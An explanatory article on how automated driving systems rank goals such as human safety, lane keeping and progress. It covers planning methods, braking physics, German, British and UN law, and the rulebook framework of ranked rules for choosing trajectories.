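# How Self-Driving Vehicles Are Taught to Put Human Safety First

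## How a self-driving system decides, and where priorities enter

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task without a human driver, within stated conditions. The task has several goals: to harm nobody, obey traffic law, reach the destination and keep the passengers comfortable. Usually one manoeuvre serves all of them. When none does, what the vehicle does depends on a priority order, a ranking of which goals come first. Engineers may have written this order down, or it may have emerged from training without anyone stating it.

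Most cars with automated steering and braking have only driver assistance, known in the industry as Level 2, in which the car steers, brakes and accelerates while a human watches the road the whole time. About half of the new cars sold worldwide in 2025 had it, according to International Energy Agency figures in Dnews' *Ο παγκόσμιος στόλος Robotaxi έφτασε περίπου τα 8.000 οχήματα*, and Global Times' *Chinese companies make new progress in driverless taxi development* puts the share in China at 70.5 percent by July 2026. At Level 3, the car drives itself in certain circumstances, with a human ready to take over. Robotaxis work at Level 4, driving without human intervention inside a defined area and set of conditions. The order of goals inside the software matters much more in a robotaxi, because a passenger cannot overrule a bad choice by the software as a Level 2 driver can.

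The stated conditions, or operating conditions, are the limits within which the developer allows the system to drive: which streets, what speeds, what weather. The developer can tighten these limits as well as expand them. In November 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, took its cars off all US freeways after a number of traffic incidents, though it kept testing there with trained specialists, according to FOX 13 News' *Waymo expands driverless rides to teens in Tampa, other U.S. cities*. Here too, people at the company chose safety over service before the cars had any decision to make on the road.

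Driverless services run mainly in the United States and China, with newer ones in Dubai and Abu Dhabi. The world's robotaxi fleet numbers about 8,000, according to the same agency figures in Dnews. Roughly half are Waymo's, which has around 4,000 cars in 15 US cities according to InsideEVs' *Uber Wants Thousands Of Robotaxis By 2027. Waymo Is Already There*. Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026) reports that Waymo's paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 a week in 2026. That is plausible, because Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculates from state regulator data that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California alone in September. 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*, reports a footprint of 30 cities for Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology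 company Baidu, but that figure appears to include places such as London, where the cars are still being tested.

### The driving loop

The software repeats one cycle many times a second. It uses readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) to locate and classify the objects around the car. A prediction step estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds. A planning step then produces a trajectory for the car, and a control step turns that trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. Each cycle uses new readings, so a new plan replaces the old one when the car has followed only a small part of it.

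A trajectory is a planned path with a time attached to each position, so it also sets the car's speed. Two trajectories can follow the same line along a street and have very different consequences for someone on a crossing, because one stops the car before the crossing and the other takes it through at 30 mph.

Priorities enter mostly at the planning step, because control only makes the car follow the plan. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for judging driving software against ranked goals, tested one simple agent that followed a given trajectory by PID control, a standard method that sets the commands from the present error, the accumulated past error and the rate at which the error is changing. This calculation reduces the gap between the car's actual and planned positions, without considering pedestrians or lane lines. Sensing and prediction limit what a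 priority can achieve. Ranking pedestrians first does nothing for a pedestrian the sensors missed, and little for one the prediction step wrongly expected to stay on the kerb.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes the company's version of the loop. One component fuses camera, lidar and radar data for rapid reactions. A second, a vision-language model (a network trained on images and text together), handles rare scenes that need interpretation, such as a vehicle on fire beside a lane that is physically clear. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car. Waymo's later post, *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, adds that vision-language models are too slow for real-time control. In an emergency that unfolds within a second, the fast component presumably has to act with little help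 from the slow one, and whatever order of goals applies has to be in place already.

### Scoring trajectories, or producing one

Planning can work in two quite different ways. In the older design the planner generates many candidate trajectories, computes a cost for each, and sends the cheapest to control. The usual cost is a weighted sum:

J(τ) = w₁c₁(τ) + w₂c₂(τ) + … + wₙcₙ(τ)

Here τ is a candidate trajectory, each c measures how badly it does on one goal (closeness to other cars, lost time, discomfort), and each w is the weight an engineer gave that goal. Several well-known research benchmarks, including nuPlan and NAVSIM, combine goals into a single score in a similar way. Chang and colleagues object that weights express relative importance only to some extent and leave out any explicit priority, though an engineer can still open the file and read them.

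A learned driver is a neural network trained to output trajectories or driving actions. In the end-to-end form, one network takes in camera images, a navigation command and the car's own state, and a trajectory comes out. Its first training is usually imitation learning, which means reproducing recorded human driving. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write the objective as

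minimise over θ: (1/N) Σ L(yᵢ, π_θ(oᵢ))

where oᵢ is one recorded situation, yᵢ is what the expert driver did in it, π_θ(oᵢ) is the network's output with its internal settings θ, and L measures the gap between the two. Training adjusts θ until the average gap over all N recordings is small. No term in this formula stands for safety or for comfort. As Yang and colleagues point out, two trajectories can lie equally far from the expert's while one is smooth and the other full of hard braking. The formula also covers only the recorded situations. On the road a small error changes what the network receives next, and a slight drift from the lane centre can build until the car leaves the drivable area. Whatever order of goals the human drivers followed is in there somewhere, spread over millions of numerical settings, and no one can look it up.

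The contrast is less sharp in practice. A developer can sample several trajectories from a learned driver and use a separate scoring function to select one, a technique that Yang and colleagues classify as test-time refinement. This restores a score that people can inspect at the end of the process, but the selection is limited to what the network proposed. If every sampled trajectory stays in the lane, the scoring function cannot make the car swerve. Waymo also avoids a pure end-to-end design. It keeps explicit representations of objects and roads alongside the network's internal ones, arguing that a network running straight from pixels to steering risks failures that nobody can explain. Waymo is describing its own product, but its reason is sound for anyone who has to check a priority order.

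### The scooter in Austin

A self-driving car's goals can conflict. In Austin, Texas, a person on an electric scooter fell into the road in front of a driverless Waymo, and the car swerved and missed them. FOX 7 Austin's *Caught on video* reported the incident from footage that Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, had posted. MotorBiscuit reports that it happened on Guadalupe Street, with the rider in a bike lane a couple of car lengths ahead. Chang and colleagues write that the car moved into the adjacent left lane and nearly crossed into the lanes for oncoming traffic. It could not both avoid the rider and hold its lane position, and they conclude that it prioritized avoiding the rider.

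The footage doesn't quite support that conclusion. A planner with an explicit ranking would have swerved, but so would one that gave a large weight to avoiding collisions, and so might a network trained on thousands of human swerves. An outside observer cannot tell which of these produced the swerve, or what the car would have done if a lorry had been coming the other way. In the paper's second case, a Tesla enters the oncoming lane to get round a large puddle, which Chang and colleagues read as passenger comfort taking priority over staying on the correct side of the road. It seems unlikely that anyone at Tesla wrote down that ranking and approved it as a general rule.

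In a simplified version of the scooter case, a car is travelling at 12 metres per second (about 27 mph) when a rider falls 15 metres ahead and comes to rest at the edge of the car's lane. The car can brake and stay in its lane, or swerve left towards oncoming traffic. The speed and distance are illustrative and do not come from the Austin footage.

### Stopping distance and impact energy

Two pieces of school physics decide how hard that choice is. Stopping distance has two parts. During the reaction time t, before the brakes act, the car covers v × t at its initial speed v. It then slows at a steady rate a, which takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, and so covers v²/(2a). Together:

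stopping distance = v × t + v²/(2a)

With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and firm braking at 6 m/s², the car in the example needs 12 × 0.5 = 6 metres to react and 144/12 = 12 metres to brake. The total is 18 metres and the rider is 15 metres away, so braking alone does not prevent the collision.

Braking does make the collision much less severe. After the reaction time, 9 metres remain. Braking at 6 m/s² over that distance reduces the square of the speed by 2 × 6 × 9 = 108, from 144 to 36, so the car reaches the rider at 6 m/s, half its original speed. Kinetic energy is ½mv², where m is mass, so half the speed means a quarter of the energy. For a 2,000-kilogram car, that is a drop from 144 kilojoules to 36. Only a small part of this energy goes into the rider, but that part also falls to a quarter. Bringing a 75-kilogram person up to the car's speed takes 5.4 kilojoules at 12 m/s and 1.35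 at 6 m/s.

| Initial speed | Reaction distance | Braking distance | Stopping distance | Car's kinetic energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s (13 mph) | 3 m | 3 m | 6 m | 36 kJ |
| 12 m/s (27 mph) | 6 m | 12 m | 18 m | 144 kJ |
| 18 m/s (40 mph) | 9 m | 27 m | 36 m | 324 kJ |

One real case within this range involved a Waymo car that struck a student pedestrian. Investigators at the NTSB, the US transport safety board, found that the car had been travelling at 17 mph before it braked. Under the assumptions used here, a car at that speed needs about 8.6 metres to stop, so it could not stop in time if a person stepped out from between parked vehicles five metres ahead.

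Swerving takes less distance. At a lateral acceleration of 5 m/s², the car needs about 0.63 seconds to shift one metre sideways, and it travels 7.6 metres in that time. With the same 6 metres of reaction distance, it has moved over after 13.6 metres, just before it reaches the rider. By then it is moving left at about 3 m/s and needs roughly another metre of width to straighten out. Avoiding the rider therefore takes about two metres of road to the left, where there may be oncoming traffic. A car travelling at 6 m/s would not need to swerve, because it could stop within 6 metres in its own lane.

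### Four places to put a priority

Engineers who want a vehicle to put its rider's safety above staying in its lane can build in that priority at four points, and a single vehicle may use several of them.

The most direct way to set priorities is a written rule with a violation score, which is zero for full compliance and rises with the seriousness of the breach. Chang and colleagues formalise 19 such goals, starting with collisions with vulnerable road users (pedestrians, cyclists and others without a vehicle body around them) and ending with passenger comfort. Their score for hitting such a person is the sum of the kinetic energy the car loses and the energy the person gains. Their score for lane keeping counts the moments the car spends outside its lane. In the simplified case, braking in lane scores 0 on lane keeping and well above 0 on the collision rule, and a successful swerve does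 the reverse. A swerve into opposing traffic also breaks a rule about the correct side of the road. Choosing between braking and swerving requires a ranking of the rules. A set of rules with its ranking is called a rulebook, which anybody can read and dispute.

Training data is the second place where priorities enter. Waymo runs software called the Critic over its driving logs to flag poor behaviour, then generates better alternatives for the same events and trains its driving software on them. Developers can also supply preference pairs, which show two trajectories for the same situation and label the better one. They could label the swerve as better than the impact. How well the system learns this priority depends on the examples. Scooter riders rarely fall in front of cars, and Yang and colleagues note that training data generally contains few recoveries from error. If the recorded humans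 mostly braked in lane, a network that imitates them will tend to do the same, even if its developers would prefer it to cross the lane line.

The third is the reward, the number that reinforcement learning trains the system to maximise, usually in simulation. Rule-based rewards combine collisions, departures from the road, progress and smoothness into one figure, so somebody has to decide how much weight each gets. A reward that takes off 10 points for a collision and adds 1 point for every second saved treats ten saved seconds as making up for a collision. No engineer would defend that trade-off, but tuning each number separately can easily produce something like it.

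The last source is the checks made while driving. Waymo's cars have a separate onboard validation layer that tests each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, and acts as a backstop if the path breaks a limit or risks a collision. This kind of check can catch a mistake from any of the other three sources, but it also needs its own priority order. If it treated the centre line as absolute, it would reject a swerve across an empty oncoming lane and leave the car to hit the rider at 6 m/s. Waymo lists both kinds of constraint in its post but does not explain which gives way when a legal path leads to a collision and an illegal one avoids it.

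## What law and ethics codes say must come first

Developers are only partly free to choose the order of a car's goals. German law requires the accident-avoidance system of a driverless car to give human life the highest priority, and forbids it to weigh lives by personal characteristics. Britain and the United Nations ask for a car that drives at least as safely as a careful and competent human, rather than ranking harms. Neither approach settles every conflict, and manufacturers still decide much of the order themselves.

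### The German commission's 20 rules

The German ranking began as advice from a commission of 14 that the federal transport ministry, then known as the BMVI, appointed in 2016. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, led the commission, whose members included lawyers, philosophers, an auxiliary bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The BMVI published the commission's 20 rules in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). The rules do not bind manufacturers, but the German Cabinet adopted an action plan to implement them, according to Traffic Technology Today.

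Most of the rules concern prevention, licensing, data and liability. Rule 5 calls for cars that drive defensively enough to prevent dilemmas, even if that means limiting where they operate. Under Rule 7, when a dangerous situation is unavoidable despite every precaution, the system must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to a person.

The commission knew that putting people before property could go wrong. Hitting a road tanker counts as property damage, but spilled oil can endanger people, and a crash that cuts a city's power may hurt people far away. It adopted the simple rule anyway because existing technology could follow it and it was likely to reduce accidents the most in most cases. That seems sensible, since a car can tell a person from a parked van far more reliably than it can predict the effects of a ruptured tanker. The commission ranked animals below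 people but put "highly developed" animals above ordinary property, without listing which animals qualify.

Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution in an unavoidable accident. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". The commission reconciled the ban on offsetting and this seemingly contradictory allowance by looking at when someone makes the decision.

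The commission relied on a 2006 ruling in which Germany's constitutional court refused to let the state sacrifice innocent people to save other potential victims. Choosing a known individual to die for several others in an emergency would be wrong for the same reason. A programmer who writes the software a year earlier, however, does not know who will be in the road. If the software lowers the risk to every road user equally, everyone has a reason to want it, including the person it eventually hits. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which benefits each person in advance even though it harms a few.

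The commission's "equal measure" condition can rule out one of two programs that prevent the same number of deaths. Suppose a city has a million pedestrians and a million cyclists, and each group suffers 10 deaths a year. One program lowers both figures to 8. Another lowers pedestrian deaths to 4 but raises cyclist deaths to 12. Both reduce the total from 20 to 16, but only the first meets the condition, because the second makes cyclists worse off. Real groups start from unequal risks. If pedestrians suffer 20 deaths per million and car occupants 4, halving both risks prevents 10 deaths per million pedestrians and 2 per million car occupants. The commission did not explain whether "equal measure" means the same fraction or the same number.

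Its members also could not agree on cases in which several people are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many the car can save. Minimizing deaths seemed reasonable to them, but they recommended further study.

The BMVI report sets out two principles that can conflict when passengers are at risk. People who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who do not (the "non-involved"), but nobody may require a car's occupants to give up their own lives. The report's example is a car on a hillside road with children playing ahead and a cliff to one side. A human driver could choose to go over the edge. The commission objected to a programmer making that choice for him, because even the right answer would be someone else's decision about his life. Together, the two principles seem to allow the car only to brake as hard as it can while staying on the road. It is unclear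 whether hitting the children after that would count as sacrificing them. It is also unclear who counts as non-involved. A pedestrian on the pavement surely does, but a cyclist or another driver may not.

### Section 1e of the German Road Traffic Act

Parliament made part of this binding in 2021, when it allowed cars without a driver to operate in approved areas. The wording now in force is in Gesetze im Internet's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), the justice ministry's online edition of the Road Traffic Act, which parliament last amended in May 2026. Section 1e lists the equipment that a driverless car needs, including an accident-avoidance system with three properties:

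- Its design aims at avoiding and reducing harm.
- When the car cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, the system considers how important each is, and human life has the highest priority.
- When the car cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, the system gives no further weight to personal characteristics.

"Legally protected interest" is a German legal term for anything the law protects, such as life, health or property. The section puts life first but doesn't rank the other interests beyond referring to their importance. It probably places preventing injury above preventing property damage, as the commission explicitly did, but an engineer has to infer that.

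Section 1e has no rule about numbers of people. The size of a group is not a personal characteristic, so a program that steers towards one person instead of three does not obviously breach the last condition, although the 2006 ruling might still count against it. The section also gives priority to neither passengers nor people outside the car, but it accepts cars approved under EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which forbids prioritizing the lives of people inside the vehicle over those of people outside.

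The act is more definite about traffic rules, at least when there is time to stop. If a car could continue only by breaking traffic law, it must enter a minimal-risk condition, which means stopping in the safest place it can and switching on its hazard lights. The government's original bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), required the stop to give the greatest possible safety to other road users and third parties. The current text also covers the car's occupants.

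After stopping, the car can propose a manoeuvre to its technical supervisor, a person outside the vehicle who can approve it or switch the driving function off. If a delivery van blocks a lane beside a solid line, for example, the car can suggest crossing the line and wait for approval. The supervisor may approve only if the manoeuvre does not endanger traffic. The supervisor can also prescribe a manoeuvre, which the car must check and refuse if it would endanger anyone. For a blocked road, the act therefore puts people's safety first, followed by the supervisor's instruction, the traffic rule and, last, making progress.

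None of this helps in the simplified scooter case, where the car would reach the fallen rider in 1.25 seconds if it didn't brake, too soon to consult anybody. Section 1e requires the car to obey traffic law and to avoid harm, in the same numbered item, without ranking them. A German court would probably forgive a swerve across the line into an empty lane, but the engineer has to guess that in advance and program the car accordingly.

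The table compares these texts with the British draft principles, which take the careful driver as their standard.

| Question | German commission (2017) | Section 1e, German Road Traffic Act | British draft principles (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Advice | In force | Draft |
| Human life against property | Preventing injury comes before property | Life has the highest priority | No ranking; minimise potential harm |
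| Animals | Below people; highly developed animals above ordinary property | No specific provision | No specific provision |
| Personal characteristics | No distinctions in unavoidable accidents | No weighting when danger to one life or another is unavoidable | No rule for emergencies; particular consideration for children, older and disabled people |
| Numbers of people | No offsetting; general programming to reduce injuries may be justifiable | No provision | No provision |
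| Passengers against people outside | People who create traffic risk must not sacrifice the uninvolved | No ranking | Minimise risk to both; no disproportionate increase for any group |
| Breaking a traffic rule to avoid harm | No provision | No order between traffic law and avoiding harm | No order between traffic law and avoiding harm |

### The careful and competent driver

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a self-driving car must be able to drive itself "safely", meaning to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally", meaning with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The act therefore does not require a car that never breaks a rule. When judging safety, the transport secretary must have particular regard to a statement of safety principles, which the government must frame around the standard of "careful and competent human drivers".

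The government published a draft of the statement in June 2026, in the consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026). The consultation was due to close on 9 September, according to the law firm CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026) expects the final version to go before Parliament in 2027. The draft has ten principles, including obeying traffic law and the Highway Code, responding to hazards, behaving predictably and taking particular care around vulnerable road users. The principles are numbered, but nothing in the draft indicates that the numbers show priority.

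The "careful and competent" standard is meant to resolve conflicts between rules. *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes that it is already a legal benchmark for human drivers in Britain. Driving below what others would expect of a careful and competent driver is careless, and driving far below it is dangerous. Courts apply the benchmark to the facts of each case, so they don't need a ranking of the rules. A careful driver who sees a scooter rider fall would move into an empty lane to avoid the rider, but not into the path of an oncoming lorry. The driver would probably have slowed down already on seeing the rider wobble.

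Before the government chose this standard, the Law Commissions, the official law-reform bodies for England and Wales and for Scotland, consulted on whether a self-driving car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who replied wanted cars safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else. When a previous government proposed the competent and careful driver standard, 56 percent of respondents supported it and 39 percent opposed it.

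Some critics think the standard is too low for a machine that never gets tired or drunk. The government replies in *Automated vehicles* that a careful driver is better than the average driver, because the average includes distracted and intoxicated people. Manufacturers add that nobody has defined a higher standard or a way to measure it. That is a fair point, but the careful-driver standard isn't defined very exactly either. The government concedes in the same paper that its call for evidence produced no clear definition.

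The UN rules use the same idea. The UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), published by the European information site Connected Automated Driving. One of the two instruments is a regulation for approving vehicles, number 185 according to the regulatory tracker GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The other is a parallel technical regulation for countries under a different treaty, including the United States, where it has no force until adopted into national law. The British paper gives early 2027 as the expected date for the approval regulation to come into force, and quotes its general requirement of safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver".

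Under the UN system, a manufacturer has to persuade an authority that its driving system poses no unreasonable risk, using a safety case that sets out claims about the system with arguments and evidence for each. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the parallel regulation also requires a safety management system, tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and monitoring after release. An engineer could meet these procedural duties and still have to decide alone how far a vehicle may depart from lane rules to keep a cyclist safe. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, described the rules as the start of an evolving framework and cautioned against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

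The careful-driver standard has a further weakness, which the German commission identified in its 2017 BMVI report. A court looks back at one emergency, with all its circumstances, and may excuse a driver who broke the law in a panic. The commission argued that such judgements are hard to turn into general rules in advance. Software developers have months to think and cannot plead panic. They need to know beforehand what a court would want, and "drive carefully" gives them little to program.

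### What US law requires

Unlike Germany, the United States has no federal or state law that ranks harms in an unavoidable collision. Federal safety standards mainly govern equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, and manufacturers certify their own compliance. The federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, can order a recall when a defect poses an unreasonable risk to safety. It can use this power to address how a car drives, but usually only after something has gone wrong.

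States regulate how vehicles operate. Texas requires a driverless vehicle to be able to obey its traffic laws, to carry a recording device and to have insurance. California requires permits, and starting in July 2026, a 2024 statute lets its police issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. A company that receives such notices has a strong reason to program strict obedience. It has no equally direct instruction about when a car should cross a painted line to avoid injuring someone, although a jury may later ask whether the company took reasonable care.

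### Small risks

The German texts are clearest about choices between harms, but such choices are rare. Cars impose small risks all the time. Passing a cyclist with one metre to spare is slightly more dangerous than passing with two, but leaving the extra metre may bring the car closer to oncoming traffic.

Taken literally, "life first" gives absurd results when the risks are very small. Suppose a car could avoid a one-in-ten-million chance of killing someone by scraping a wall, causing €1,000 of damage. A rule that always puts life above property would require the scrape, which amounts to spending €10 billion for each death prevented. The rule would also keep the car parked, since every journey carries some risk of death. Engineers therefore need a threshold below which a risk to life no longer overrides everything else, but Section 1e doesn't give one.

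An expert group appointed by the European Commission made 20 non-binding recommendations in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020). The group doubted that regulators could prescribe exactly what a car does in an unavoidable crash. It proposed examining how the car distributes risk among road users throughout its driving, and accepting the outcome of a crash if it follows from a fair distribution. The group also wanted cars to reduce the extra danger that pedestrians and cyclists face. It listed three possible responses to conflicts with traffic law: change the rule, let the car break it, or hand the decision to a human.

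That covers everyday driving much better than the German ranking, but "fair" needs a definition before anyone can program it. The British draft has the same problem because it rules out a "disproportionate increase in risk to any group" without giving a figure for what is disproportionate.

### Telling compliance from breach

Some requirements are easy to check. An inspector can put a car behind a blocked lane and see whether it stops, proposes a manoeuvre and waits. The ban on using personal characteristics is harder to check. A tester could run the same simulated emergency with an adult and then a child in the road, but if the car swerves further for the child, the reason could be either a breach of the ban or a reasonable assumption that a child would move less predictably.

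The British draft makes this harder because it calls for particular consideration around children, older adults and disabled people. A car that slows down near a school has to recognise children. Under the German rules, the same car may use that recognition to drive cautiously but must ignore it once danger to one life or another has become unavoidable. None of these texts specifies exactly when that point is reached. A driving system trained on data may also have no separate step where an engineer could switch the recognition off.

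The British government considered but rejected a numerical standard, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. Trials in Britain will be too small to give statistically meaningful results for some years, collision records have gaps, and the figures would arrive only after the minister had authorised the car. Its draft relies on observable behaviour instead. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete standard for automated lane-keeping, which defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. This gives assessors a known human standard to apply. A draft UN guidance document from May 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, offers explanations and examples but creates no new obligations.

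The German act requires the vehicle's keeper to store 13 kinds of data, including position, speed, acceleration and software version, when there is an accident, a near miss or an unplanned swerve. The list does not include the trajectories that the car considered and rejected, so crash investigators may be unable to tell whether the car had no better option or ranked its options wrongly.

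## Writing the priorities as ranked rules

The law sets a few priorities, such as human life above property, but leaves most of the order open. Engineers have to fill in the rest and express all the priorities in a form that a planner can compute. They usually use weighted sums or hard constraints, but both fail in ways that matter for safety. Ranked rules avoid those failures but have another serious problem, because a strict ranking lets even the smallest gain in safety override everything else.

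### The price inside a weighted sum

Suppose a planner scores each path on two goals:

cost = 1,000 × probability of injury + seconds of delay

Suppose a planner scores each path by multiplying its injury probability by 1,000 and adding its delay in seconds, then takes the path with the lowest score. A path with an injury probability of 0.002 and no delay scores 2. A path with a probability of 0.0001 and a five-second delay scores 0.1 + 5 = 5.1. The planner takes the first path, which saves five seconds but is twenty times as likely to injure someone.

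Raising the weight fixes this case but not every case. At 10,000 the costs become 20 and 6, so the planner chooses the safer path. But if that path takes 20 seconds longer instead of five, its cost is 21 and the planner chooses the riskier one again. For any weight w, the planner chooses the riskier path whenever the seconds it saves exceed w times the injury probability it adds. A larger weight means that more seconds must be saved to justify the same added risk, but a large enough saving still justifies it. For a fixed list of paths, an engineer could always find a weight large enough to give the right answer, but the engineer has to choose the weight before anyone knows which paths will be available on the road.

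Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn, a computer scientist who has worked on autonomous vehicles in industry and at universities, argues in Iowa State University's *For autonomous robots, not all rules are equal* that no single weight can express the idea that safety comes first. She also objects that blending every goal into one number makes it hard to see why a robot acted as it did. This problem grows with the number of goals.

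### When every path breaks the limit

The usual alternative is to make safety a hard constraint. The planner discards every path that violates it and picks the best of the rest, which works as long as at least one path remains.

If the simplified scooter case also has a lorry in the oncoming lane, the car can neither stop before it reaches the fallen rider nor swerve without hitting the lorry. Every path includes a collision, so the planner discards them all. Firm braking would still halve the impact speed, but a hard constraint doesn't distinguish between braking and not braking, because both end in a collision.

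*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) describes controllers that compute steering and braking by solving a small optimisation problem at each time step, with safety written in as constraints. These problems can easily become unsolvable once they include the real limits of the brakes and steering. In the paper's example, a pedestrian walks into the car's lane, and the car cannot avoid every collision, stay in its lane and keep above the minimum speed all at once. A reasonable driver would slow below the minimum speed or leave the lane. To make a controller do the same, engineers have to rank the constraints by which it should relax first.

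### What a rulebook is

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) presented a general way to write priorities as ranked rules in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. They worked at nuTonomy, a self-driving car developer owned by the car-parts company Aptiv. In their rulebooks, the rules and their priority order together determine which outcomes are better than others.

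A rule is a function r that gives every outcome x a violation score r(x). An outcome includes the car's trajectory and the movements of everyone else in the scene. Censi and colleagues wanted the scores to be useful even when the car has to break the rule. For a 45 km/h speed limit, the score can count the seconds the car spends above the limit, so the sooner the car slows down again, the lower its score. If the score were 0 when the car stayed below the limit and 1 otherwise, exceeding it for one second would score the same as exceeding it for ten minutes. For harm to people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid a collision still brakes.

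The priority order is a preorder, meaning that every rule ranks at least as high as itself, and that if A ranks at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. One rule can rank above another, two rules can rank equally, or a pair can be left unranked. For example, *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) ranks avoiding collisions above using turn signals correctly, gives staying in the drivable area the same rank as respecting lane direction, and leaves the safety of property and the safety of animals unranked relative to each other. The German ethics commission would have ranked property and animal safety where highly developed animals are involved.

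The order on outcomes follows from a single condition:

x is at least as good as y if, for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y)

Outcome x may do worse than outcome y on a rule only if it does better on a more important rule. If every rule has its own place in a single ranking, this becomes a lexicographic order, in which the top rule decides and lower rules only break ties. Censi and colleagues prove that the order has no cycles, so if x beats y and y beats z, z cannot beat x. They also don't treat any problem as impossible. When all outcomes are terrible, the car must "choose the least catastrophic option", which, with the lorry in the other lane, means braking.

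### Four paths past an obstacle

In their main example, a car has an obstacle ahead in its lane and can take one of four paths. Each path gets four scores. The first three are 1 if the path breaks the corresponding rule and 0 otherwise, and the last is the path's length.

| Path | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the lane line | Passes too close to the obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
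| b | 0 | 0 | 1 | second shortest |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0 | second longest |
| d | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

The rule against blockage ranks highest and path length lowest. Lane keeping and clearance sit between them, unranked against each other.

Path b is better than a, even though it is longer, because a is blocked and blockage ranks above length. Paths c and d also beat a, because blockage ranks above lane keeping too. Path c beats d because they score the same on the first three rules and c is shorter.

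Path b passes too close to the obstacle and path c does not. Only a better score on a rule ranked above clearance could make up for that, and the only such rule is blockage, where both score 0. Path c does worse than b on the lane line, and it also has no better score on a higher rule to make up for it. Neither path is therefore at least as good as the other, and b and d are unranked for the same reason. Unranked paths are not tied, because a tie requires identical scores on every rule. Under the rulebook, the vehicle may take either b or c, because no path beats them, but not a or d.

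### Filling in the gaps

A company can then refine the rulebook in three ways. One is priority refinement, which ranks two rules that the original left unranked. If lane keeping ranks above clearance, the order from best to worst becomes b, c, d, a. If clearance ranks above lane keeping, it becomes c, d, b, a. Censi and colleagues tried both rankings in planning runs for nuTonomy's research car, a Renault Zoe, with a stationary vehicle in the way. The planned path stayed inside the lane but passed too close to the vehicle when lane keeping ranked higher, and crossed the lane line and left enough room when clearance did.

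Rule aggregation merges rules of equal rank into one, and it can do this with a weighted sum. In another run, the team merged a penalty for changing lanes near a junction with a penalty for turning, and the chosen path depended on the weight. A rulebook can therefore use weights, but only to trade off goals that someone has already ranked as equally important. Two rules with no ranking between them can't be merged this way until someone gives them equal rank.

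The remaining operation, rule augmentation, adds a new rule below all the others. The position matters because a new rule at the very top can reverse an earlier verdict. In the four-path example, a top rule against touching lane lines would rank the blocked path, a, above c. Censi and colleagues prove that their three operations preserve every strict preference in the original rulebook.

This suggests that the state could rank some rules and leave manufacturers to rank the others. Konstantin Slutsky, a mathematician who helped to develop rulebooks, told Iowa State University that a law could put avoiding harm to humans or property first and let companies decide whether staying in lane matters more than staying away from the kerb. Section 1e of the German Road Traffic Act already resembles a partial rulebook of this kind. But under a law like the four-path rulebook, one company could sell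 cars that squeeze past obstacles and another could sell cars that cross the line, and both would comply. Legislators who leave two rules unranked in effect approve both kinds of car, so they should do it deliberately.

*Formal Specification and Control Synthesis of Autonomous Robots Using Rulebooks*, by Wongpiromsarn, Slutsky and Emilio Frazzoli of ETH Zürich (IEEE Transactions on Robotics, February 2026), develops the theory further. It shows that engineers can refine any rulebook into a single ranked list without contradicting it, and that a best option under the list is also a best option under the original. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) restates this result. A list is convenient for software, which can work down it in order, but it loses information. A planner that ranks lane keeping first produces b and keeps no sign that c was equally permissible.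 Crash investigators should therefore have the original rulebook as well as the list.

According to Iowa State University, the paper also shows that rulebooks can express logical rules ("if a pedestrian is present, always yield"), goals such as minimising travel time, and constraints, all in one framework. The team reports from its own tests that its planning algorithms did better than standard methods in situations where those methods fail.

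In 2019, nuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules for driverless operation in a limited area. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in roughly a dozen ranked groups, down to rare cases such as not scaring farm animals. They considered the order of the groups open to discussion, except that human safety must come first. They also thought that priorities concerning safety and liability should be set by regulation after a public debate, rather than by engineers.

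### The 19 rules of ScenicRules

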